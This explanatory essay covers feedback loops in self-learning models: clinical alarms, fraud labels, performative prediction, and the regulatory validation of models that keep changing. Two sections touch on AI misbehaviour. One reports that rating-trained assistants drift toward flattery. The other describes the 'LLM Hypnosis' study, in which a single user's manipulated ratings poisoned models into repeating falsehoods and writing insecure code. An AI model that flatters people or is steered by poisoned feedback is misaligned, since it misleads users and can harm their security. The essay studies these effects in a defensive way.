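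Doctors may search differently while the software is on, even if they lose no lasting skill. Zhou cites an experiment with colonoscopy videos in which viewers' eyes travelled a significantly shorter distance when the software was marking polyps. If viewers look mainly at what the software marks, they are less likely to find what it missed. Laboratories can examine only the growths that doctors find, so a polyp that both doctor and software overlook gets no label.

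If doctors became worse at working without the software, it would also look better by comparison. In 44 randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with such software and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether part of that gap could reflect such a decline. Zhou thinks that explanation is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in the comparison groups had already used AI. Anyone who measures a model against its own users should make the same check.

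### Pleasant answers

Users of an AI assistant often can't tell whether an answer is right, since many asked because they didn't know, but they can tell whether it was clear, quick and agreeable. A thumbs-up therefore measures mostly how the answer felt, and a reward based on it favours flattery, such as telling people their business plan is excellent. For example, users who tried OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o before its launch liked it.

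This bias differs from a fraud analyst's mistake because the user was asked whether they liked the answer and truthfully said yes. Recruiting more users or more careful ones wouldn't help, because the developer is asking the wrong question. Ratings are good evidence about tone or layout, where the user's opinion is what matters. They are also more trustworthy when the user can test the answer at once, for example by running code, though code that runs can still be insecure.

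Most users also never press either button. Those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed, so ratings have a version of the selective labels problem.

### Votes with a motive

Some people give false feedback on purpose. For example, a cardholder can dispute a payment they made. On a public assistant, anyone with an account can vote, and a vote can affect what the assistant tells everyone else.

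In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a single user who steered a language model towards false statements and then rated those answers favourably. They trained small open models on 2,000 ratings, 10% of them from this user. When later given a true and a false statement about an invented animal, a model chose the false one up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before training. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would have missed the change.

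The effect of manipulated ratings depended mainly on their number, and much less on their share of the total. With 100 manipulated ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose a false piece of financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without manipulation. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings do little to cancel the manipulated ones because they concern other things, and the manipulator may be the only person rating an obscure topic.

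The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. It generally reverted to what it had learned earlier, and even when half of 10,000 ratings were manipulated, it repeated the falsehood in only 16% of answers. The exception was code, where the model wrote an insecure connection in 60% of its solutions after 200 manipulated ratings. This may be because it could already produce the insecure pattern, and the ratings only had to make that pattern more likely. Hillel and colleagues could not test the safeguards of commercial assistants, which may filter suspicious votes. Their results show that developers need such filters, but not that any particular assistant is vulnerable.

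### How each regulator treats feedback

The FDA separates a clinician's opinion from the truth about the patient. In its guidance on change control plans, it expects the maker to justify its choice of reference standard. If the standard relies on clinicians' evaluations, the FDA suggests that the maker explain how many clinicians took part, their qualifications, what information they had and how the maker combined or adjudicated their views. The maker should also consider how uncertain the standard is, how to handle missing or ambiguous answers, and whether the standard for an update differs from the one used for the original authorisation. These are example questions, not legal requirements, and a maker can skip any that don't apply.

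One of the FDA's questions deals directly with automation bias. When the reference standard may contain errors, the agency asks whether those errors are independent of the device's errors, given the patient's true condition, or positively correlated with them. Suppose a clinician's answers are the reference standard, and the clinician and the device each get 10% of yes-or-no cases wrong. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 18% of cases, so the device will look worse than it is. If the clinician always copies the device, they will never disagree, and the device will look perfect.

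The FDA also asks how the maker will prevent people from maliciously adding or deleting data, which it gives as an example of unauthorised access. The manipulator in Hillel and colleagues' experiment doesn't quite fit that description, because they used the same buttons as everyone else.

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and other US banking agencies write that user feedback "provides business insights that enhance future development". They seem to mean comments such as a manager telling developers that a result looks odd, rather than software turning many analysts' decisions into training data the same night. The guidance does mention checking the quality and relevance of data and comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, which it says also helps to evaluate expert judgement where a model's design depends on it. An examiner could use these passages to ask about analysts' labels, but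 the agencies do not suggest asking whether two analysts would agree on a case or whether they had seen the model's score first.

### A clinician silences a correct alarm

The difference matters when people's reactions conflict with the truth. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. Its maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it catches) within a fixed margin of the original version's.

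Suppose the software catches all 40 emergencies in a test period and also gives 60 false alarms. Clinicians silence all the false alarms and 10 of the correct alarms. The maker labels every silenced alarm as false and retrains the software, and the new version raises no alarm in any of those 70 cases. Judged by the clinicians' clicks, it gives no false alarms and catches all 30 remaining emergencies, but its actual sensitivity has fallen from 100% to 75% because it now misses the 10 emergencies whose alarms were silenced.

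The FDA's questions would probably expose this. The maker would have to explain why a click by the person nearest the bed is the most suitable evidence of the patient's condition. The patient's outcome would not be enough evidence either, because the clinician may have silenced the alarm while already treating a patient who then recovered. The maker would need experts to review the records and judge whether the patient was unstable when the alarm sounded, preferably without knowing that it had. The new version fails that standard unless the permitted margin is very large.

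The bank supervisors' view of feedback is useful here too, although their guidance doesn't apply to hospitals. A developer who treated the 10 clicks as insights would ask the clinicians why they had silenced correct alarms. If staff were already at the bedside, the developer could let them pause the alarm during treatment, and would have no reason to teach the model that these patients were well. But someone has to ask before the clicks go into training, and the guidance doesn't tell banks to do that.

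A fraud analyst who fails to reach a cardholder can make the same mistake by marking a fraudulent payment as genuine. The bank's model will train on that label the same night. If the cardholder later disputes the payment, the bank can correct the label, perhaps a month late. The hospital has no equivalent of such a dispute, so the silenced alarm stays labeled as false until somebody reviews the patient's record.

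## How a model changes the data it learns from

An accurate label can still mislead the next version of a model if the previous version helped cause the outcome that the label records.

Suppose a hospital alarm flags 100 patients who each have a 60% risk of deteriorating if untreated. Staff respond, treatment halves the risk, and 30 deteriorate instead of 60. The developer then retrains the model on these records. Every label is correct, but the outcomes reflect the treatment that the alarm prompted, so the new version puts the risk for patients with these vital signs at 30%. The alarm sounds only at 40% or more, so the next 100 such patients get no alarm and no early treatment, and 60 of them deteriorate.

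Retraining once more would bring the alarm back, because the newest records show a 60% risk again. The version after that would stop raising it. Training on all past records instead of only the newest would just delay this failure until the fourth version. If each version adds the same number of records, the estimated risk falls from 60% to 45%, then 40%, then 37.5%.

### Feedback drift and other kinds of change

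Feedback drift is a change in a model, or in its training data, that the model itself causes by affecting outcomes or the people who give feedback. The alarm changed outcomes, but a model can also change the people, as when clinicians grow used to an alarm and confirm it without examining the patient. Data drift has causes outside the model.

Engineers use the term concept drift when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, for example when the same vital signs come to indicate a different risk. The term doesn't specify the cause. A new antibiotic could halve the risk for patients with certain vital signs, and so could an alarm that gets them treated sooner. The hospital's records might look the same in both cases.

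The right response, however, depends on why these patients are safer. If the antibiotic protects them whether or not the alarm sounds, the developer should retrain the model so that the alarm no longer sounds for them. If they are safer only because of the alarm, retraining will harm them. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes simulations in which retrained sepsis models outperformed unchanged ones after outside shocks such as COVID-19, but we can't infer from that result what retraining does when the model itself caused the change.

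Some models affect their own labels less than others. Blocking a card doesn't change whether an earlier payment was fraudulent, so the bank's response doesn't affect that payment's label. When a model predicts a future event, however, someone can act on the prediction and change the outcome. A fraud model can still affect which frauds the bank sees later, because fraudsters may abandon a method that the model catches.

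### The theory of performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a mathematical theory of models that influence what they predict. In this theory, deploying a model with weights θ results in a distribution of cases and outcomes, D(θ), whereas standard theory assumes the same distribution whatever the model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts a single case z. The model's performative risk, PR(θ), is its average loss over cases drawn from D(θ).

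A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would predict better on the data this one brings about, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

A stable model need not be optimal. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and the same arithmetic applies to a lender. Suppose that without any influence from the lender's predictions, risky applicants would default 70% of the time and safe ones 30%. A high predicted risk brings a high interest rate, which makes default more likely, and a low predicted risk does the reverse. For every 10 points the prediction is from 50%, the true default rate moves 2 points further from 50%. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, which match the default rates that result. The optimal model predicts 83% and 17%, although the true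 rates are then 77% and 23%. Its average squared error is slightly lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated predictions push outcomes towards the extremes, which makes them easier to predict. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, which doesn't account for the harm of extra defaults among risky applicants.

Repeated retraining is certain to reach a stable model if ε < γ/β. Here, ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. The distributions that two models bring about differ by at most ε times the distance between their weights. γ is the least upward curvature of the loss around its minimum, and a larger γ means the best weights move less when the data change. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the weights or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance keeps shrinking if this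 factor is below 1. Otherwise, retraining may never settle.

The alarm fails this condition for its 100 patients. A tiny change in weights can move their score from 40% to 39%, and then nobody treats them, so no value of ε is large enough to bound the resulting change in the data. In a similar example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model's predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

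Retraining can settle if staff respond gradually. Suppose that for every 10 points of predicted risk, they do enough to lower the actual risk by 5 points. A prediction of 60% again leads to an actual rate of 30%. The retrained model predicts 30%, so staff do less and 45% deteriorate. The next version predicts 45%, and 37.5% deteriorate. With further retraining, the prediction and the actual rate both approach 40%. The model is then accurate, but 10 more patients in every 100 deteriorate than under the first version, which predicted twice the actual rate.

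*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses gradual responses like this one, where the outcome equals b times the prediction plus a part that doesn't depend on the model. In the example, b is −0.5 and the other part is 60%. Plain retraining converges when b is between −1 and 1. Penalising large predictions can make retraining converge even when the model's influence is stronger, but it also shrinks the predictions, which is dangerous for an alarm with a fixed threshold.

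Hardt also shows how to work out the feedback from three successive versions of a model. The predictions went from 60 to 30 to 45, changes of −30 and +15. Dividing the second change by the first gives b = −0.5. The part that doesn't depend on the model is then 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 60%, which is the risk without treatment and the number the alarm should use. The method takes little work, but it assumes nothing else changed between versions. If the hospital's patients also changed, the ratio mixes data drift with feedback drift.

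When no single model is stable, a developer can still look for a stable mixture of several models and pick one at random for each use. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) studies how to reach such a mixture with few releases, because releasing a model often takes far more resources than collecting data. This would be especially useful to device makers, whose releases may require a regulator's approval.

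### Accurate predictions that do harm

The alarm's predictions are self-defeating because acting on them makes them wrong. A self-fulfilling prediction leads people to act in ways that make it come true. Its harm is harder to notice because the model looks accurate.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that wants to spare some dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It trains a model to predict who will live another six months, and treats only patients with a good outlook. The model learns, correctly, that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the people it helps most.

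Suppose, for illustration, that half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and that when the centre treated everyone, 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours and 60% of the others lived six months. Without radiotherapy, only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours live that long. The model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are further apart. A reviewer who judged the model by its AUROC would think it had improved. In numerical experiments with treatments that help on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

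Comparing predicted with actual survival would reveal a problem, since the model predicted 40% survival and only 20% of patients survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions match the outcomes both before and after deployment, the model has made no difference, because it either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment has no effect. A mismatch after deployment can therefore be a sign that the model has changed patients' outcomes, for better or worse.

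Retraining removes that sign. The next version predicts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, 20% of them survive, and the centre keeps withholding the treatment that would have helped. Because this version's predictions match the outcomes exactly, it is stable, meaning that retraining it again changes nothing.

The error can also grow with each round of retraining. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a 9% chance to patients who have severe lung failure and have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses them ECMO, they die, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0%. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the model can't learn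 that these patients would now benefit, because none of them receives it.

A falling score is no easier to interpret than a rising one. Suppose a model directs treatment to high-risk patients. If nobody got the treatment before, a fall in AUROC means the treatment is helping. If everybody got it before and the hospital now withholds it from low-risk patients, the same fall means those patients are doing worse. These rules hold in the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, with two kinds of patient who were all treated the same way before the model was introduced. Real hospitals are more complicated, but the problem remains. Van Amsterdam and colleagues object that the FDA's principles on monitoring and change control seem to focus on predictive performance, which could lead a hospital to keep a harmful model or withdraw a helpful one.

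### What the simulations assume

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a model that predicts death in intensive care, using real records of about 31,000 stays at a Boston hospital. In the simulation, a doctor who believes a false prediction of death gives only palliative care, and the patient dies. That death then becomes a training label for the next version of the model. When doctors always believed the model, the share of survivors it wrongly predicted would die rose from update to update. AUROC stayed level in one of the tests, so a developer who watched only that measure would have missed the problem. A model that was never updated outperformed one retrained on the altered records, although the updated model was much better when predictions didn't affect the records.

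Adam and colleagues assume a very large effect, and they call their analysis a worst case. About 10% of these patients died, and the model initially predicted death for 20% of those who survived, or 180 of every 1,000 patients. If doctors believed every prediction, deaths per 1,000 patients would rise from 100 to 280, which any hospital would notice. The damage was slower when doctors trusted the model less, but Adam and colleagues didn't test any constant level of trust below 50%.

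In a comparison of ways to update a model, updating on only the newest records did worst, and keeping the original training data in the mix limited the damage. The advice for data drift can be the opposite, because a model trained only on the latest year of data adapts fastest.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, tested milder assumptions on records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. They varied the share of correct alarms that prevented the outcome from 5% to 75%. They also assumed some neglect, so that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated safe had the bad outcome after all. In one experiment they retrained a model of death in intensive care after each of a series of periods, setting it each time to catch 90% of deaths. They measured specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly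 rates as safe:

| Share of correct alarms that prevented a death | Specificity after one retraining | Average specificity over all retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 50% | – | 0.41 |

The averages are more reliable than the results for any single period, since even the baseline varies widely between periods. Oddly, preventing deaths ten times as often increased the average loss only from 0.12 to 0.19. Part of the damage at 5% may come from the assumed neglect, which was the same at every level. If about a tenth of the patients die, the neglect alters roughly as many labels as the prevented deaths do at the 5% level. The experiment is good evidence that a small number of altered labels can hurt a retrained model, but weaker evidence that the alarm's success causes the harm.

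Vaid and colleagues also found that one model can distort the data used to train another. They simulated an alarm for kidney injury, which can lead to death, and trained a new model to predict death. When half of the correct kidney alarms prevented the injury, 185 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data disappeared, and the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. A hospital that reviews its models one at a time would have no reason to look for this effect.

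The evidence on credit also comes from a simulation, in which Perdomo and colleagues combined 18,357 real credit records with invented applicant behaviour. Applicants could adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better score without becoming more likely to repay. The model stabilised within a few rounds of retraining when these adjustments were small, but never did when they were large. Nobody has measured how much a real bank's applicants would adjust their features, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the bank's model would stabilise.

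A recommendation system's predictions can stabilise and still be wrong. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulation in which each decision to recommend something or not shifted the chance of a positive response by 20%. The model started out unbiased, but after about 10,000 steps its predictions had stabilised at about 0.2 above one group's true interest and 0.2 below the other's. Some users would keep receiving recommendations on a subject that didn't interest them because they had clicked on similar things before.

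Evidence from deployed systems is harder to interpret. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) uses 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans to study an algorithm that estimates patients' risk for the US Veterans Health Administration. The algorithm's positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who go on to have the predicted outcome, fell. That decline alone is not evidence of feedback drift. The value could have fallen because staff successfully helped the veterans the algorithm flagged, or because the veterans' health or the hospitals' record-keeping changed.

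The argument for feedback drift is sound, but the size of the drift in practice is unknown. In each of these simulations, the researchers chose how strongly predictions would change outcomes or behaviour. Even the unusually full records from TREWS, the sepsis alarm, show only how often clinicians responded, not how many patients would have fared worse without a response.

### Remedies and their costs

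The simplest remedy is to record which predictions staff acted on and what treatment they gave. A developer with such records could see that the 30% rate came from treated patients. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals start tracking this immediately, because otherwise the altered outcomes stay unmarked in patients' records. They acknowledge that a hospital may have to stop using its models until it has tracking software.

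The developer then has to decide what to do with the treated patients. Leaving them out removes many of the sickest people, so the model trains on fewer examples of deterioration. Recording treatment as a model input keeps them in the data, but in simulations by Vaid and colleagues, models relied too heavily on this input and did worse on later patients. Neither approach fully repaired the damage. Adam and colleagues had more success by dropping every patient the model had flagged, but in their simulation every altered label belonged to a flagged patient, which made the fix unusually effective.

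Records are also not enough if staff treat every patient the alarm flags, because the developer then cannot learn what happens to flagged patients without treatment. Similarly, a lender has no repayment records for applicants it rejected.

Another option is to model cause and effect, by estimating what would happen to a patient with and without treatment rather than predicting what will happen. The alarm could then keep sounding for patients whose risk without treatment is 60%, however many of them staff save. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this approach, known as prediction under intervention, but note that it needs detailed data, ideally from randomised trials. With ordinary hospital records, the developer has to assume that the data include every important reason why staff treated some patients and not others. If doctors treated the patients who looked worst, but the records don't include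 how patients looked, the treatment will seem less effective than it is.

A developer who knows from a trial that the treatment halves the risk can double the observed 30% to recover the untreated risk of 60%. This works only if everyone flagged got the treatment. If staff treated only 80 of the 100 people flagged, 36 would deteriorate, and doubling would give 72%.

The most direct remedy is to leave a random share of decisions uninfluenced by the model. The hospital would switch off the alarm for a few patients, chosen by chance, and the developer would learn the untreated risk from them. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, calculate how many cases it takes to find out whether predictions change outcomes at all. They assign predictions at random and compare the two groups' outcomes with a standard statistical test. The minimum number in each group is

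N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

where s is the sum of the two outcome rates, d is the difference between them, and 3.84 is the test's cut-off at the 5% significance level. For rates of 60% and 30%, N is about 22. If treatment only lowered the risk from 60% to 55%, N would be about 750. These are bare minimums, at which the test would miss the effect about half the time. Catching it four times in five takes roughly twice as many patients.

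For the alarm, that means no alarm sounds for about 44 patients whom the model would have flagged. About 13 of them would deteriorate as a result, and the hospital might have to repeat the exercise as treatments and patients change. Withholding alarms is hard to justify once doctors know that the treatment works. The review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that ethical, regulatory and clinical constraints can all limit such untreated groups, and Adam and colleagues doubt that clinics would accept randomised predictions. A lender can keep an untreated group more easily, because it would risk only money by offering the ordinary interest rate to a few randomly chosen high-risk applicants.

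Hospitals can test a model with a cluster-randomised trial, in which some wards or hospitals get the model and others don't, and researchers compare how all their patients fare. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of whether a model is safe to use. But Balcarcel and colleagues point out that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. If a model changes every month, a trial could test the practice of using and updating it, but not each version.

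Researchers can also compare patients just above the alarm's threshold with patients just below it. If the threshold is 40%, patients at 41% and 39% are nearly alike, but only the first sets off the alarm. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts this method to models that are updated during the study. The method doesn't require anyone to withhold alarms on purpose, but it fails if staff can alter the inputs to push a patient over the threshold. It also provides little information about the alarm's effect on patients far from the threshold, such as someone whose risk is 60%.

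Switching off the alarm for a random group of flagged patients is still the clearest way to tell feedback drift from an outside change. Suppose the recorded risk of flagged patients has fallen from 60% to 30%. If 60% of the patients without the alarm deteriorate, the alarm is responsible for the improvement and must stay on. If only 30% deteriorate, something else has made these patients safer, and the retrained model is correct to stop flagging them.

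## What validation can establish about a model that will change

A hospital can learn what one version of a model's alarm does by switching the alarm off for a random group of patients. If the developer retrains the model a month later, the hospital will be using a version that nobody has tested.

Validation is testing and critical review of whether a model is fit for its stated use. Someone who validates a locked model examines exactly what people will use. With a self-learning model, they can validate one version (one set of weights), but the result holds only until the next update. They can also validate the procedure that produces the versions, which includes the sources of feedback, the rules for turning feedback into labels, the training software and the tests before release. Approving the procedure could, in principle, cover versions that don't exist yet.

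### The argument for validating the procedure

The argument has four premises:

1. A review of one version goes out of date too soon to protect anyone.
2. The procedure stays the same while the versions change.
3. A procedure that has produced good versions so far will probably go on producing them.
4. If it does produce a bad version, a test before release will catch it.

If all of this is true, reviewers should concentrate on the procedure and leave individual versions to the test before release.

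Reviews go out of date too soon for a fraud model that retrains every night. In experiments by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, 77% of alerts were fraud under one way of training and 73% under another. A bank would need to check about 1,450 cards per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, with the usual 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there. At 100 checks a day, that takes about two weeks per version. But if a hospital's alarm changes once a year and a review takes two months, the review covers the remaining ten months of use.

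Whether the procedure stays the same depends on the people in it as well as the software. If experienced analysts leave, the same code will train on different labels. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area and approves the models they use to calculate capital. In its guide to these models, the ECB (2026) expects banks whose labels rest on human judgement to give staff clear guidelines and to analyse regularly whether some people label systematically differently from others. That analysis would expose one analyst who is stricter than the rest, but not a whole team that has gradually come to trust the model's score.

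Training also involves chance, for example in the order the software processes the examples, so one procedure can produce different versions from the same data. The ECB expects validators to evaluate how much a model's results depend on this randomness and on the settings the developer chose. A bank could train its fraud model 20 times on the same data and compare the alerts. If they differ widely, good results from one version are weak evidence about the procedure. The ECB also expects banks to store the random seeds, and in some cases the exact order of the examples, so that someone else can rebuild a version.

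A good track record is weaker evidence when the releases are not independent. If 5% of releases were bad, and each were an independent draw under the same conditions, the probability of 60 good releases in a row would be 0.95^60, or less than 5%. But successive nightly versions share nearly all their training data, so 60 good ones may be no stronger evidence than a handful of independent ones.

The track record can even be misleading when a model affects its own labels. The first version of the hospital alarm saved patients, and the records of those patients made the second version fail. Testing the first version could therefore have led a reviewer to approve an update procedure that produced a failing model. To test the procedure itself, the reviewer would have to follow the whole loop, including how staff respond, through at least one update.

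This premise is closer to true for the fraud model, because the model doesn't change the outcomes that its labels record. The bank can replay last year's data night by night, training each version only on the labels the bank would have had at the time. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues did something similar, so their results are evidence about ways of retraining rather than about any one model. But a replay can't reproduce how fraudsters would have reacted to a different model.

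The last premise depends on the quality of the test before release. If one nightly version in ten is harmful and the test catches 90% of the harmful ones, the bank will release a harmful version on three or four nights a year. If the test catches half, the bank will release one on about 18 nights. The test will catch very little if it relies on the same faulty feedback as the training, for example when a maker judges an alarm by the clicks of clinicians who silenced it.

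### Effective challenge in banks

The Federal Reserve and the other US agencies build their guidance, SR 26-2, around "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts. These experts must know enough to find a model's faults, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get the faults fixed.

Validators assess whether the model is conceptually sound by examining its design, its assumptions, the choice of data and the developer's own tests. For a fraud model, they might ask why the developer pools analysts' labels with delayed labels, since pooling loses most of the benefit of the analysts' work. They also review outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what happened.

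An expert can find some faults by reasoning, before they appear in the data. For example, someone who asked where the hospital alarm's labels came from could predict that retraining would silence it. The guidance also recommends assessing how models depend on one another. In a hospital, that might reveal that an alarm distorts another model's training data, as the kidney alarm did in Vaid and colleagues' simulation.

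Banks generally validate a model before its first use. SR 26-2 allows exceptions, such as when there is an urgent business need. In those cases, the bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people concerned and consider restricting its use. For example, if fraudsters begin a new kind of attack on a Friday, the bank could release a retrained model that night. Until experts have reviewed the model, the bank could use it to choose only 20 of the 100 cards that analysts check.

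How often a bank validates a model depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. The agencies don't explain how to apply this to a model that changes every night. Experts can't review 365 versions a year, so the practical reading is that they review the update procedure thoroughly from time to time and rely on automated tests in between.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is more specific about who should review a model than the American agencies, which consider the rigour of a review more important than whom the reviewers report to. In SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, the PRA expects banks with approved capital models to have validators and developers report to different managers. Later reviews can usually be less detailed than the initial one, and their frequency should depend on how much risk the model poses.

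The PRA also expects banks to test material changes in models that adapt automatically, by comparing the outputs before and after the change with actual outcomes. This is difficult for a fraud model if analysts check only the cards the old version chose. Suppose the old and new versions each choose 100 cards, 80 of which are the same. The new version's other 20 cards have no labels yet. If the bank counts them as free of fraud, the new version can look worse even if it found more fraud. For a fair comparison, analysts would have to check all 120 cards on the two lists.

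In July 2025, the ECB revised its guide, partly to clarify how banks may use machine learning (ECB, 2025). The ECB expects validators to question whether a model's complexity is justified and to look closely at its performance on "out-of-sample" and "out-of-time" data. Out-of-sample data are cases that the developer did not use to train the model or choose its settings. Out-of-time data come from a different period, as when a bank trains on payments up to March and tests on April's. The guide covers only capital models, but both tests would also suit the fraud model.

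Tests on data from a different period can reveal problems hidden by the more common method, which is to split one dataset randomly into training and test cases. The PRA met 21 firms in October 2025 to discuss their use of AI. In its slides for the meetings, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), it warned that a random split may not reveal that a model will fail elsewhere, since both parts share the dataset's peculiarities. Standard statistical tests also tend to assume that cases are independent and that conditions stay the same, which is often false for such models. Banks often test a model on clean data when it will face messy data, or people trying to fool it.

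The PRA is also sceptical of tools meant to explain a model by ranking its inputs by importance. These tools assume that the inputs are unrelated to one another, which is seldom true. The PRA's researchers found that when inputs are related, the tools can rank minor inputs above important ones. The ECB, by contrast, expects banks to use such tools to understand machine learning models, though it also wants validators to assess the tools at least once a year.

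The Bank of England (2026) reports that several participants at roundtables with regulated firms thought validation in its current form could not keep up as generative and agentic AI spread, because understanding how increasingly complex models turn inputs into outputs isn't feasible. They wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring what the whole system does. They are probably right that understanding a complex model's weights isn't feasible, but experts can still understand where its labels come from, who might have influenced them and what happens after an alert. For a self-learning model, those are some of the most useful things to review.

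None of these bank supervisors sets a general pass mark for models such as the fraud model. SR 26-2 refers to thresholds that the bank has established, and the PRA expects a bank's board to set its own thresholds for acceptable performance and its own tolerance for errors. A bank can therefore review its fraud model's reasoning carefully and still have no figure at which it must reject tonight's version.

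### A medical device's pass mark

The FDA recommends that a medical device maker's plan for future changes explain how the maker will develop, validate and implement them while keeping the device safe and effective for all its intended patients. For a retrained model, the maker would normally test each new version on cases that represent those patients, judge its answers against a reference standard that the maker has justified, and release the version only if it meets an acceptance criterion. The maker sets this threshold before testing, because a maker that saw the results first could choose a threshold that the new version had already met.

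The maker also needs sequestered test data, meaning cases it keeps away from the people and processes that develop the model. With a self-learning model, a patient in the test set may return to hospital, and clinicians' reactions to new alerts about that patient could then enter the training data. It is therefore safer to sequester patients than individual records.

Suppose the maker of the hospital alarm considers a sensitivity of 85% too low and hopes its new version achieves 90%. With 280 real emergencies in the test data, it could require the new version to catch at least 248. A version with a true sensitivity of 85% would have about a 5% chance of passing, and one with 90% would have about an 80% chance. A hospital with 1,000 patients a month passing through its monitored wards, one in 20 of whom has an emergency, would need almost six months to supply 280 emergencies.

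A good overall result can hide a bad one for a smaller group. If a tenth of the emergencies involve children, a version that catches 92% of adults' emergencies but only 70% of children's will still catch about 90% overall. The maker can report results for children separately, but only about 28 of the test's 280 emergencies would involve children, which is too few for a firm conclusion. Running the same test on children alone would take 280 emergencies among children, or about 2,800 in all if the maker collected them from ordinary admissions.

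Sequestering the test data also doesn't correct for the model's effect on outcomes. If the maker sets aside records of patients whom staff treated because of the alarm, the test data show the same lowered risk as the training data. The retrained model then looks accurate, and the maker may release it even though it won't raise an alarm for future patients like them.

### Reusing the test data

The usual way to check an update is to presume that it is unacceptable unless results on a new test set are good enough to show otherwise (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022, *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*). But good medical test data are hard to get, so makers are tempted to use the same test set for many updates. This reuse can cause two problems.

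A worthless update may pass validation by chance. If 20 worthless updates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. This is true even if every update gets a fresh test set.

The developer may also end up fitting the model to the test. If they see the exact score after each attempt, they can keep any change that raised it, even one that helps only on those 280 emergencies. The software can do the same without anyone intending it, for instance by training 20 candidates and releasing the one with the highest test score. If all 20 have a true sensitivity of 85% and their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 89% on average, which is enough to pass.

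A fresh test set for each update prevents this kind of learning, but a worthless update can still pass by luck. Stricter thresholds reduce that risk. If the maker lists all 20 updates in advance and sets the threshold so that a worthless update has a 0.25% chance of passing instead of 5%, the chance that at least one worthless update passes is at most 5%. The maker then needs about 630 emergencies to keep the same 80% chance of approving a good version.

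When updates depend on earlier test results, the maker can reuse a test set safely only by limiting what the developer learns. Feng and colleagues describe earlier methods that either round the scores (Blum and Hardt, 2015) or add random noise to them (Dwork and colleagues, 2015), so that the developer can't tell whether a tiny improvement is real. But these methods need "immensely large datasets" to guarantee protection, so Feng and colleagues study the most extreme restriction, in which the developer learns only whether each update passed.

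This makes it possible to count every update the developer might submit. The second update can depend on whether the first one passed, and the third on both earlier results, which gives 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible updates in three rounds and 2^T − 1 in T rounds. The simplest correction divides the 5% equally among all of them, including the ones the developer never submits. With 20 rounds there are just over a million possible updates, so each is allowed about a 1 in 21 million chance of passing by luck. Even so, the test set needs less than seven times as many emergencies as a single ordinary test, because the chance of a lucky pass falls very quickly as a test set grows.

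The table gives approximate requirements for testing 20 updates of the alarm, assuming that a version with a true sensitivity of 90% should have an 80% chance of passing each test:

| How the maker tests 20 updates | Emergencies needed | Chance that at least one of 20 bad versions passes |
|---|---|---|
| One test set, 5% threshold | 280 | About 64% if results are independent; more if the developer learns the test |
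| A new test set each time, 5% threshold | 5,600 | About 64% |
| One test set, all updates listed in advance, 0.25% threshold | 630 | At most 5% |
| One test set, developer learns only pass or fail, threshold of 1 in 21 million | 1,900 | At most 5% |
| A new test set each time, 0.25% threshold | 12,600 | At most 5% |

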